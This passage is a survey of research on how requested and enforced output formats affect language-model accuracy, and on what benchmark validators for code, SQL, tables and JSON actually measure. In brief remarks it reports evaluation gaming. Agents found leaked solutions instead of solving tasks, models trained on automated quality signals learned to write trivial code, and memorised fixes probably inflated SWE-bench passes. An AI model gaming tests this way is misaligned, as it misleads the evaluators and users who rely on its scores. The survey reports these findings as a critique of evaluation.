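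### The reply, and a second test of the same tasks

In November 2024, the company dottxt published *Say What You Mean*, a reply to the study in which Kurt argued that the prompts were at fault. One JSON-mode prompt for the last-letter task told the model that it "must use the tool" but did not mention JSON, describe a tool or name any fields. The prose prompts explained how to lay out the answer.

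Kurt also rescored Llama 3 8B's recorded prose answers to one version of the last-letter task. A strict text pattern found the right answer in 35 percent of them, Claude 3 Haiku found it in 57 percent, and a slightly broader set of patterns found it in 61 percent. The replies were the same each time, so the 26-point difference came entirely from the scoring method.

He then ran Llama 3 8B again with a prompt that showed the required JSON object, with the reasoning field first. Enforcing the format raised accuracy from 77 to 78 percent on GSM8K, from 73 to 77 percent on last letters and from 41 to 44 percent on swapped objects. These gains are small. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so the 4-point gain there amounts to 6 questions. dottxt makes Outlines, so it has an interest in the result.

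The JSONSchemaBench team, whose members do not work for dottxt, repeated the three tasks with Llama 3.1 8B and Kurt's prompts:

| Engine | Last letters | Swapped objects | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 52.6% | 80.1% |
| XGrammar | 51.2% | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| llama.cpp | 52.0% | 52.6% | 82.4% |
| Outlines | 53.3% | 53.0% | 81.6% |
| Guidance | 54.0% | 55.9% | 83.8% |

No engine lowered a score, and Guidance raised all three by more than 3 points. A mask could still cause errors. For example, if a model begins to write 89,000 and the decoder blocks the comma, the model might write 890000 instead. But such errors seem to have been either rare or outnumbered by the errors the engines prevented.

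Both tests mainly measure the decoder's effect, because the runs without an engine used the same JSON prompts. They don't show whether the model would have done better in prose. Kurt compared the two on the last-letters task, where prose scored about 65 percent and requested JSON 73 percent. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, found the reply very compelling for Llama 3 8B but did not conclude that formats are harmless in general.

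Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effect of a format from that of the instructions that come with it. They considered five possible causal structures and checked which fitted GPT-4o's results on eight reasoning tasks: only the instructions affect the output, only the format does, neither does, or both do in one of two ways. Accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same depending on the task, but the causal analysis found no effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios. In three of the other five, the effect depended on the particular instructions. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

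### The Format Tax: most of the cost comes from the request

Lee and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They tested six open and four closed models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate science questions, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing tasks. The schemas were simple, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. A correct answer counted even if its format was broken. Each reply could run to 8,192 tokens.

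The next table gives each model's average over the three reasoning tasks and the four formats, without hidden reasoning. Enforced results for Claude and Grok cover only JSON.

| Model | Accuracy in prose | Change when the format is requested | Change when it is also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
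| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 |

With the most detailed prompt, requesting a format lowered the six open models' scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues also looked at each combination of open model, task and format separately. Of the 39 combinations with a statistically significant loss, 36 already had it before enforcement. Adding examples or a description of the grammar to the prompt did not remove the loss.

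Asking for a format did not lower the scores of the three newer closed models. The only large drop came when a mask forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML. Its maths score fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Its JSON scores stayed close to its prose scores, so Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output covered little besides JSON.

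When Lee and colleagues replaced their program for marking the maths answers with a model judge, the average drop in score from requiring a format shrank from 10.1 to 6.6 points on those problems. About a third of the apparent drop had therefore come from the marking program.

Requiring a format seems to change how much working the model writes down, which may explain the remaining drop in quality. About 71 percent of the structured replies were shorter than the same model's prose reply to the same question, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Right answers most often became wrong when the format made the reply much shorter or much longer.

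These figures leave out the main benefit of enforcement, which is valid output. Averaged over all the prompts, enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 percent and lowered accuracy from 57.3 to 55.7 percent. Accuracy in prose was 61.5 percent. A validator would have rejected almost half of the unenforced replies, including some with correct answers. On a benchmark that uses one, enforcement would be well worth the 1.6-point loss in accuracy.

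Requiring a format can also affect tasks that have no right answer. Lee and colleagues found that asking five models for LaTeX lowered a model judge's ratings of their writing by about 5 to 16 points, and removing the markup before judging barely changed the ratings. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) examines free choices, such as naming a tree, where 94 percent of answers were "oak". It measures how unusual an answer is in bits, so an answer given by half the models has 1 bit and one given by a quarter has 2. Asking for a data format lowered the average from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, so the answers became more alike.

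### An experiment with the opposite split

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, used the same three runs and found that the decoder accounted for most of the drop in quality. The test used 200 GSM8K problems, with five runs per model and hidden reasoning turned off.

| Model | Prose | JSON requested | Request cost | JSON enforced | Decoder cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 3.4 | 55.2% | 25.3 |
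| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.8% | 79.5% | −5.7 | 75.1% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | −4.2 | 93.9% | 1.2 |

Requesting JSON helped two of the models, while enforcing it caused Llama to miss an additional quarter of the problems. Verma concludes that the loss from enforcing JSON in the decoder depends on the model, and that developers should measure it on the model they plan to use.

In the first version of this experiment, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2 percent in prose, although it normally solves over 90 percent of these problems. Verma had left the model's hidden reasoning on, and most replies reached the token limit before giving an answer.

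On tool calls, by contrast, enforcing the schema did not lower accuracy for any of the three models Verma tested on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already wrote valid calls every time, and their accuracy did not change. Qwen3-8B's valid calls rose from 84.5 to 100 percent and its correct calls from 52.0 to 57.5 percent. Choosing a function and filling in its inputs takes less written reasoning than solving a maths problem, so enforcing a format probably does less harm.

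### Output limits and long schemas

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that requiring a format lowers answer quality only a little when a model has capacity to spare, but a lot when the task already stretches it. The main test uses 100 of the hardest problems from a competition maths set. The JSON prompt is 1,774 characters long and requires a restatement of the problem, lists of known and unknown values, a strategy, numbered steps with checks, and more.

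A long prompt might do damage by itself, so Fan added a control that asks for the same content in prose. Here are the averages over three runs:

| Model | Short prose prompt | Detailed prose prompt | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku lost 36.2 points in total, 8.0 from the detailed instructions and 28.2 from the JSON format. On GSM8K, which was easy for all the models, JSON changed no score by more than 4 points.

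Most of Haiku's loss came from an output limit of 2,048 tokens. At that limit, 49 percent of its JSON replies stopped before the end, and nearly all of those were wrong. None of its short prose replies had this problem. Raising the limit recovered most of the accuracy:

| Output limit | Haiku's accuracy in JSON | Unfinished replies |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 52.5% | 49% |
| 4,096 tokens | 81.7% | 9% |
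| 8,192 tokens | 84.0% | 2% |

A 4.7-point gap with prose remained. GPT-4o mini needs another explanation, because none of its replies hit the limit and a higher limit barely helped. Fan thinks keeping track of brackets, field names and quotation marks competes with doing the maths. The experimental results fit this idea but are not direct evidence of it.

Haiku's score fell as the schema grew, from 90.3 percent with only a reasoning field and an answer field to 86.0 percent with a list of steps and 55.3 percent with the full schema. Leaving out the reasoning field could lower scores even more. GPT-4o scored 56.3 percent in prose and 58.7 percent with the two-field schema, but 17.0 percent when it could return only the answer.

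Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears unaffected by the schemas in these results, but its score with the longest one is in some doubt. When Fan later repeated that test, Sonnet scored 60 and 63 percent instead of the earlier 93, while its scores in the other conditions did not change. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider ran the model and kept the original figure. Until someone repeats the test again, the 93 percent score is weak evidence that a strong model can handle any schema.

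Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, a difficult school maths competition. Its accuracy fell from 96.2 percent in prose to 91.0 percent in JSON. Ten problems were right only in prose and three only in JSON. If the format made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 9 percent of the time, so the drop could be chance. The model also lost 4.0 points on graduate science questions, which could be chance too. Combining the two sets makes the loss statistically significant, but Fan decided to combine them only after seeing the data.

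### Why the studies disagree

Some of the conflicting results come from tests of the same model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points from structured formats in Lee and colleagues' test but lost 36.2 in Fan's. Lee and colleagues used two fields and allowed 8,192 tokens, while Fan used a long schema and allowed 2,048. With the higher limit, the loss in Fan's test falls to 4.7 points.

Verma and JSONSchemaBench both tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K problems and asked for JSON, and the scores before the format was enforced were almost the same, 80.5 and 80.1 percent. Enforcing the format lowered the score by 25.3 points in Verma's test and raised it by up to 3.7 points in JSONSchemaBench. The difference therefore cannot be explained only by the model doing worse when its output is constrained. The schema, the prompt or the software must also have mattered, and the JSONSchemaBench schema included a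 field for reasoning before the answer.

The effect of asking for a format on accuracy also depends on how hard the problems are. When asked for JSON, Qwen3-8B gained 4.2 points on GSM8K, where it already scored above 90 percent, but lost 9.1 points on Lee and colleagues' competition maths. A format that makes a model skip a step does little harm when the problem needs few steps.

In most of these cases, accuracy fell when the format led the model to write less reasoning before its answer. This can happen because the schema has no reasoning field, the answer comes first, the reply runs out of tokens, or the model just writes less. Reddy and colleagues' example fits this pattern, because the schema had only an answer field and the model got the equation wrong by stopping one step before the end. Extraction needs less reasoning, which may be why enforcing the schema had mixed effects on the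 accuracy of values in ExtractBench and lowered it only slightly in STAGE-Eval.

A benchmark that asks for JSON can test whether the format lowers scores by running the same tasks in prose, with equally detailed instructions and the same output limit. It should also report how many replies were unfinished. Without such a control, readers can't tell whether a low-scoring model lacks the skill or had too little output space to use it.

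### Reasoning first, formatting second

One remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before it has to format its answer. The simplest way is to put a reasoning field at the start of the schema. This worked well in Kurt's and the JSONSchemaBench team's tests, but in *The Format Tax*, open models still gave worse answers even though the schemas included such a field.

In a more thorough method, the model answers in prose and a second call converts the reply to the required format. Tam and colleagues found that most models kept almost all their accuracy this way, although Llama 3 8B made some mistakes in the conversion. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the second call significantly improved results for 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, by 6.8 points on average, and worsened them for 2. The two-call method uses about twice as many tokens and takes longer.

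Reasoning models can do something similar in one call by using hidden reasoning before replying. This improved 43 of the 72 combinations, by 9.2 points on average, but worsened 11, mostly on logic puzzles. It did not help with writing. For Claude Opus 4.7 on AIME, hidden reasoning raised the JSON score from 91.0 to 94.7 percent.

Fan's prompt for models without a scratchpad has them think and then format the answer in the same reply, in phases labeled "THINK" and "FORMAT". With this prompt, Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3 to 82.0 percent, compared with 89.0 percent when it answered in prose. GPT-4o mini's rose from 37.4 to 56.7 percent, compared with 59.6 percent in prose. When GPT-4o mini had to reply with only a tool call, its accuracy fell to 10 percent because it had nowhere to write its working.

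Other methods build the switch into the decoder, which also guarantees the format. CRANE (2025) lets the model reason in free text until it writes an opening delimiter, «, then applies the grammar to the expression that follows, up to the closing delimiter, ». Its developers proved that a model limited to a finite set of outputs, with no room for reasoning, can solve only problems that need a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the input. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) points out that CRANE needs elaborate prompts, usually handles a single field, and cannot ensure that the final answer appears between the delimiters.

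Their own method, In-Writing, switches only once:

1. The model reasons in prose with no mask.
2. The decoder watches for a trigger, such as an opening curly bracket or the token that ends a reply.
3. When the trigger appears, the decoder applies the schema, and the model writes its JSON object with the reasoning still in view.

A curly bracket can also appear in a calculation, for instance in a set of numbers, which would cut the reasoning short. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by using only the end-of-reply token as the trigger.

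| Llama 3 8B | Prose | Schema enforced from the start | Prose, then a second call | In-Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.2% | 48.9% | 74.7% | 77.9% |
| Last letters | 41.9% | 28.0% | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Swapped objects | 1.0% | 15.7% | 27.0% | 39.2% |

The prose scores are too low to be a fair baseline. Each question about swapped objects has five options, so guessing would get about 20 percent right, but prose scored 1 percent. The validator accepted a prose answer only if it followed a set phrase such as "answer is:" and matched the gold answer exactly, so it rejected replies that ended with the right person's name instead of the letter. The two-call method is a fairer baseline. In-Writing clearly beat it on swapped objects, beat it by about 3 points on GSM8K, and was level with it on last letters, without needing a second model to convert the reply.

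## The benchmarks compared: what a pass shows in each

A pass shows something different in each of the four benchmark families, because their validators run different checks and compare the output with different things.

| Benchmark | Model gets | Model emits | Checks | Compared with | Main known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | name and description of a function | Python function | unit tests | outputs of the gold function | near its ceiling, probably contaminated |
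| LiveCodeBench | contest problem | program | tests | expected outputs | newest problems date from April 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified and Pro | issue or problem statement, copy of the project | patch | the project's tests | behaviour the tests require | tests demand details the task leaves out |
| Spider | question, small database | SQL query | clause by clause, or by running | gold query or its result | wrong queries pass by luck |
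| BIRD | question, database, written evidence | SQL query | running | gold query's result | errors in questions and gold queries |
| Spider 2.0 | question, company-scale database | SQL query | running, extra columns allowed | gold result | errors in questions and gold queries |
| JSONSchemaBench | schema | JSON object | parsing, schema rules | the schema only | no check on values |
| SOB | text, question, schema | JSON object | parsing, schema rules, exact values | gold object | fails synonyms and reordered lists |
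| ExtractBench (Contextual AI) | PDF, schema | JSON object | parsing, schema rules, a rule per field | gold object | one schema supplies 84% of the field checks |
| RotoWire | basketball report | tables | headers and cells | gold tables | a renamed heading fails correct cells |
| WideSearch | request with fixed columns, web search | table | headings, row keys, cells | gold table | questions are public |
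| StructEval | description, or a file to convert | one of 18 formats | parsing or rendering, required items | list of items or questions | wrong values can pass |

### One cancelled order in four formats

A shop has five orders, for 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 dollars. The customer cancelled the last one, so the right total is 100. Suppose a model overlooks the cancellation whatever format it writes. In JSON it returns `{"total": 150}`. In SQL it leaves out a condition:

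```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE status <> 'cancelled'  -- gold query
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders                              -- model's query
```

Its Python function makes the same mistake and adds up every order it receives. When the task is to list the orders that count towards the total, its table has five rows instead of four.

| Artifact | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| JSON object | schema: the total is a number and at least 0 | pass |
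| JSON object | gold value of 100 | fail |
| SQL query | run on data with a cancelled order: 150 against 100 | fail |
| SQL query | run on data without one: 100 against 100 | pass |
| Python function | tests include a cancelled order | fail |
| Python function | tests do not include one | pass |
| Table | F1 over rows | 0.89 |

The schema check would accept any total of zero or more. The value check always catches the error if the gold answer is right. The query and the function both fail to exclude cancelled orders, so their tests catch the error only if the test data includes a cancelled order. Spider's test suites would very likely include one, because they are built to distinguish the gold query from "neighbour" queries. Deleting a condition is one way to produce a neighbour, and deleting this one gives the model's query. Mutation testing would show whether the Python tests lack such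 a case.

The table gets a score rather than a pass or fail. Four of its five rows are right, so precision is 0.8. It contains all four gold rows, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 / (1/0.8 + 1/1), or 0.89. But a program that adds up the amounts in this table gets 150, which is 50 percent too high.

Cell scoring can mislead just as much by giving too low a score, as with the renamed rebounds column. If the four correct amounts appeared under the heading "Price" instead of "Amount", exact matching would give them a cell F1 of 0.

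### Where the wrong marks come from

Tests that check too little are the main source of false passes in code and SQL. In the audit of BIRD, Jin and colleagues had to change the databases for 6 of the 100 questions they sampled, because a wrong query returned the same result as the corrected one on the original data. Adding tests helps only with behaviour that somebody thought to test. On BaxBench, a set of back-end programming tasks that Kadam reviews, attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. In Kadam's own runs, leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks of SusVibes, which uses whole projects.

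Maintainers may reject a patch even when it passes the tests and fixes the problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared SWE-bench's automatic grades with maintainers' decisions on whether to merge patches. Maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the gold patches, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model with 34 percent of its patches merged would score 50 percent. After this adjustment, the merge scores were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores on average.

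Over-strict tests reject correct answers. This problem is worst where the tests come from a real project, because its developers didn't write them to grade benchmark answers. It also occurs in SQL benchmarks. For seven of the Spider 2.0 questions in Jin and colleagues' audit, the validator fails any answer that keeps quotation marks in the results, although the questions don't include this requirement.

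A model can also pass strict tests by remembering the answers. Kadam gives 97.00 percent as the top score on SWE-bench Verified on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's February audit had found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 500 tasks. A system with that score solved 485 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. Some of those passes may have been lucky guesses, and the audit may have judged some tasks too harshly, but memory of the original fixes probably explains a good part of the 67. The research institute Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

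Wrong gold answers do the most harm in SQL benchmarks. In code benchmarks, running a gold function against hand-written unit tests easily reveals contradictions between them. A gold query usually has no independent check because its result defines the right answer, so a missing `DISTINCT` can remain in the answer key for years.

JSON benchmarks that check only the schema rarely fail a correct answer, because they check so little. In the scores Singh and colleagues published for 21 models on the Wikipedia passages, schema compliance and value accuracy have a Spearman correlation of about 0.08, which is close to none. An invalid answer scores zero on values, which should link the two measures, but 17 of the models comply in 96 to 100 percent of cases, so the schema check barely separates them. Schematron-8B, a small model, ranks third on compliance and nineteenth on values, while GLM-4.7 ranks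 sixteenth on compliance and first on values.

Partial credit hides errors in table benchmarks and in StructEval. It helps researchers see which of two models gets closer to the correct output, but it is much less useful to someone whose software needs the whole object to be correct.

### What the defences cost

Benchmark builders rarely publish what their defences cost in money, so the comparison has to rest on effort.

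| Defence | What it guards against | What it leaves | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | contamination | flawed tasks, which outsiders cannot inspect | new tasks, plus control over who sees them |
| Fresh tasks | contamination | differences in difficulty between old and new tasks | collection that never ends |
| Stronger tests | false passes | wrong gold answers, and new false fails | mostly computing: 75 minutes instead of 1.2 to run Spider's gold queries |
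| Expert audit | bad tests, vague tasks, wrong gold answers | contamination after release | three developers for each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks |
| Audit by a model | the same flaws | missed errors and false alarms | up to 30 rounds of queries per BIRD question, then human review |

Private and fresh tasks address the same problem, and Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, explains how to use either to measure it. An evaluator collects unreleased tasks that resemble the public ones in features such as programming language, project size and expected patch size. The same model then attempts both sets with the same tools and the same scoring:

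**inflation gap = score on public tasks − score on matched unreleased tasks**

The 8.2-point gap between GPT-5's scores on SWE-bench Pro's public and private tasks is not a reliable measure of score inflation, because nobody matched the two sets for difficulty. Matching is hard in practice. Jarmak describes a comparison in which models did about three times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on control tasks, and six times as well at finding the right file. The researchers had not established that the two sets were equally difficult, so some of that advantage may not come from contamination.

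A stricter version comes from question answering. Haimes and colleagues (2024), whose work Jarmak summarises, built a matching version of a public benchmark and used it only after it passed four statistical tests of similarity. Some of the 20 models they tested still scored higher on the public version, by up to 16 points. The size of that gap may not carry over to code.

Private sets also become less reliable with reuse. Each time developers run an agent on the same tasks and keep whatever change raised the score, they fit the agent to those tasks, even if the model stays the same. Jarmak therefore treats the record of who has used a private set, and how often, as part of the measurement. Recent tasks are easier to collect for a team that already has a stream of solved problems, but they can also be of a different kind from the older ones. Agents have sometimes found leaked solutions instead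 of solving the task, so keeping a test set out of the training data is not enough.

Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret also prevents outsiders from auditing them, so readers have to trust the builders' own checks. The audits of BIRD and Spider 2.0, for example, covered only questions with public gold queries.

Among the remaining defences, audits by a model seem most worth the effort, as long as people make the final decision. Jin and colleagues' agent gives an annotator its report within minutes. It raised some false alarms and missed some known errors, but its flags helped confirm about 42 percent more flawed examples in BIRD than SQL experts had found on their own. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, however, engineers found more broken tasks than the agent review did.

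Stronger tests are still necessary, because once an audit has found a gap in the tests, a new test that closes it can check every later artifact with almost no extra effort.

### Whether skill in one family predicts skill in another

Models that rank high on one benchmark generally rank high on others. Epoch AI compared model rankings on about 15 benchmarks and found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

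Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, went further and tried to predict missing scores. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fills less than a quarter of the possible combinations. Their method first converts each percentage s to log(s / (100 − s)), so that going from 90 to 99 percent counts for slightly more than going from 50 to 90. It then puts all benchmarks on a common scale and predicts

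**score = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂**

where u₁ and u₂ are two numbers that describe the model and v₁ and v₂ are two that describe the benchmark. When they hid half of a model's known scores, the typical prediction was 4.6 points off. Adding more than two such factors made the predictions worse.

The main factor in the data is general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks tend to rise with it. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the closest to a JSON test among the benchmarks singled out, is one of the five that track this factor most closely. The other factor separates long-context and coding benchmarks, including BigCodeBench and MBPP+, from web search and competition mathematics. A model can therefore be somewhat better at code than expected from its general capability.

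These results overstate how informative a single test is. An error of 4.6 points is larger than the gap between the leading models on most benchmarks in this field. The finding that two factors explain over 90 percent of the variation comes from small blocks of the data with no missing scores, one of which has only six models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found a general component, but it accounted for only about half of the variation.

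How closely two benchmarks agree also depends on which models are compared. If a comparison runs from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, nearly any two benchmarks will rank the models in much the same order. Epoch AI points this out about its own correlations and expects more disagreement among models released close together, which are the ones people compare when choosing between current models.

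Narrower comparisons find weaker links. *APTBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that have not yet had instruction training, compared general tests, including EvalPlus, with agent tests such as SWE-bench Verified, and most of the correlations were weak and negative. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge, though HumanEval's ceiling may partly explain this. Skill varies even among code tasks. *DevBench* (2026) tested nine models in six programming languages, and the correlations between kinds of task ranged from 0.16, between using a library's functions and working out what code is for, to 0.74, between working out what code is for and continuing a pattern.

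Nobody seems to have run one set of models on code, SQL, tables and JSON and published the correlations between their scores. The closest evidence is *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), which tests how well models write tree-structured expressions as text and read them back. JSON objects are also trees, so the skill is related. Scores on this test correlated strongly with code benchmarks and least with mathematics, but each correlation is based on only seven to ten models, nearly all open.

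Rankings can change a good deal within one family, too. Singh and colleagues' three kinds of source use the same scoring method, apart from a more lenient rule for missing fields on PDFs and meetings, and their published scores give these correlations between the rankings on value accuracy:

| Sources compared | Models | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages and PDF pages | 21 | 0.69 |
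| Wikipedia passages and meetings | 20 | 0.71 |
| PDF pages and meetings | 20 | 0.50 |

All three are below Epoch AI's overall median of 0.73 for separate benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked eighth on the Wikipedia passages, nineteenth on PDF pages and sixth on meetings, while GPT-5.4 ranked third, ninth and thirteenth. Some of the change in rank on PDF pages comes from invalid answers, which score zero. Rankings also vary by format. Among three small models that *StructEval* tested on writing its five text formats, Phi-3-mini had the lowest average, 47.4, but the best score on one of the five, 93.5.

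Chance adds to the disagreement. Jarmak cites a study of 60,000 agent runs in which scores from single runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Two agents three points apart on a leaderboard could easily swap places on a second run. Jarmak recommends running each system at least three times and comparing two systems task by task, which reduces noise because the same tasks are easy or hard for both.

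Correcting a benchmark can change how its systems rank more than switching to a different benchmark. After Jin and colleagues' repairs to BIRD, the 16 systems moved by five places on average. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.32, less than half the median correlation Epoch AI found between pairs of separate benchmarks. The 16 systems were probably closer in strength than the models in Epoch AI's data, which would lower the correlation for BIRD.

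## Open-ended tasks that no validator can mark

Jin and colleagues could repair BIRD because an expert can work out the right answer to each question. But much of the work people give language models has no single right answer. If a manager asks why sales to Acme Corp fell last quarter, a model could look at prices, order sizes or late deliveries, and several different replies would be useful. No gold answer could cover them all, and no program can tell the useful replies from the useless ones.

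The sales question is open-ended because it has many acceptable answers. Other tasks are open-ended because quality depends on the reader. For example, an explanation that suits an accountant may not suit a new customer. Sometimes the model must also decide what counts as success. When METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

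### Open-ended parts of code, queries, tables and JSON

Every family of structured output has a part that a program can mark and a part that needs judgement.

| Artifact | A program can check | A reader has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Code | the function returns the right outputs | another programmer can understand and extend it |
| SQL query | the result matches the gold result | the query is a useful way to investigate the manager's problem |
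| Table | the cells agree with a gold table | the columns are the ones worth having |
| JSON object | types, numbers, names | an explanation in a text field is clear and complete |

Benchmarks often mark open-ended output as if it had only one correct answer. SOB gives full credit for a `reasoning` field only if it repeats the gold explanation word for word, and arXiv2Table compares a model's columns with those that one set of authors chose. Most code benchmarks don't mark qualities that a validator can't check, such as style and maintainability. Kadam cites a study that found style or maintainability problems in 1,930 of 4,066 programs by ChatGPT.

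### What a program can check in prose

A program can still count things in free writing. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of about 500 prompts, each with one or more instructions that a program can verify. The 25 kinds of instruction cover features such as length, keywords, layout and punctuation. A prompt in this style might be: "Write to Acme Corp about its overdue invoice. Use at least 50 words, mention the word 'invoice' at least three times and do not use commas."

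The validator counts the words and the uses of the keyword, and searches for commas. IFEval reports the share of individual instructions that a model followed and the share of prompts where it followed all of them, which were 83.6 and 76.9 percent for GPT-4. It also reports a looser score, because a harmless opening line such as "Sure, here is the letter:" can break a rule. The looser score accepts a reply if it passes after the validator removes the first line, the last line or the asterisks that mark bold text.

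IFEval usefully measures whether a model follows exact instructions, but it does not measure the quality of the writing. A polite and accurate payment reminder to Acme would pass, but so would a letter that demands the wrong amount, or one that only repeats the word "invoice" fifty times.

Code style checkers have a similar limit, and models can learn to satisfy them without improving the code. When Kadam had models revise their programs after reading a checker's warnings, the number of warnings fell, but a model judge rated the revised code lower for every model he tested. His review also describes models trained against automated quality signals that learned to write trivial code.

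### Patches that pass the tests but need more work

METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined whether code that passes a project's tests is also usable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours each on average. Its patches passed the developers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 issues and judged whether the project could accept it without substantial extra work. None of the 15 met that standard, including the four that had passed the tests.

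| Fault | In the 4 patches that passed | In the 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

Apart from the first row, the two groups look much alike, so passing the tests did not predict the quality of the rest of the work. One issue asked for a function that cuts a text into pieces without splitting an emoji made of several characters. The agent's function worked, but it was longer than the developers' version, did not use an existing function that would have helped, and came with inadequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to finish that patch, and 26 minutes on average for the four that had passed. The sample is tiny, the reviewers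 did not maintain the projects, and both projects have unusually high standards.

METR's larger study, published in March 2026, addressed some of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 of the original human patches, without knowing which were which. METR used the human patches to measure how strict the reviewers were. After METR adjusted for that strictness, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the models' test-passing patches. The adjustment reduced the gap between the test scores and the merge rates from 34.9 percentage points to the 24 points mentioned earlier.

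Maintainers rejected some patches for style and others because they did not fix the issue or broke something else. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. METR also expressed the results as a time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

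The maintainers were also an imperfect standard, since they accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, all of which the projects had merged. They rated about 85 percent of those patches as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement between reviewers concerns finishing touches. METR also notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompts might remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the gap may have changed since then.

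### Word-overlap scores

The oldest substitute for a validator is a score for how closely a reply resembles a reference text. Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, tested two of them, BLEU and BERTScore, on replies in ordinary sentences. These examples come from their paper:

| Gold answer | Reply | Correct? | BLEU (0–100) | BERTScore (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
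| 1,375 | Dawson City had a population of 1,375 | yes | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 1,375 | the city had a population of 45,000 | no | 0.0 | 0.81 |
| since 1908 | the team had existed for 91 years by 1999 | yes | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| since 1908 | the team began in 1974 and had existed for 25 years | no | 1.0 | 0.82 |

For the second question, both scores rank the wrong reply above the right one. The replies are full sentences and the gold answers are only a word or two, so nearly all the compared text is irrelevant to the answer.

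Wolff and Hulsebos then prepared 350 replies, half of them deliberately wrong. To produce them, they gave a model the table row that held the answer, and for the wrong half they first replaced the answer with another value from the same column. On both measures, the scores of right and wrong replies overlapped too much to distinguish right replies from wrong ones.

A model judge, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, did far better on the same replies, accepting 95.8 percent of the correct ones and rejecting 99.2 percent of the wrong ones. But the judge had the gold answer in its prompt, so it only had to decide whether two statements agreed. That makes it a good replacement for exact matching in a benchmark such as SOB, though these results don't show that a model can judge a task that has no gold answer.

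### Model judges without a gold answer

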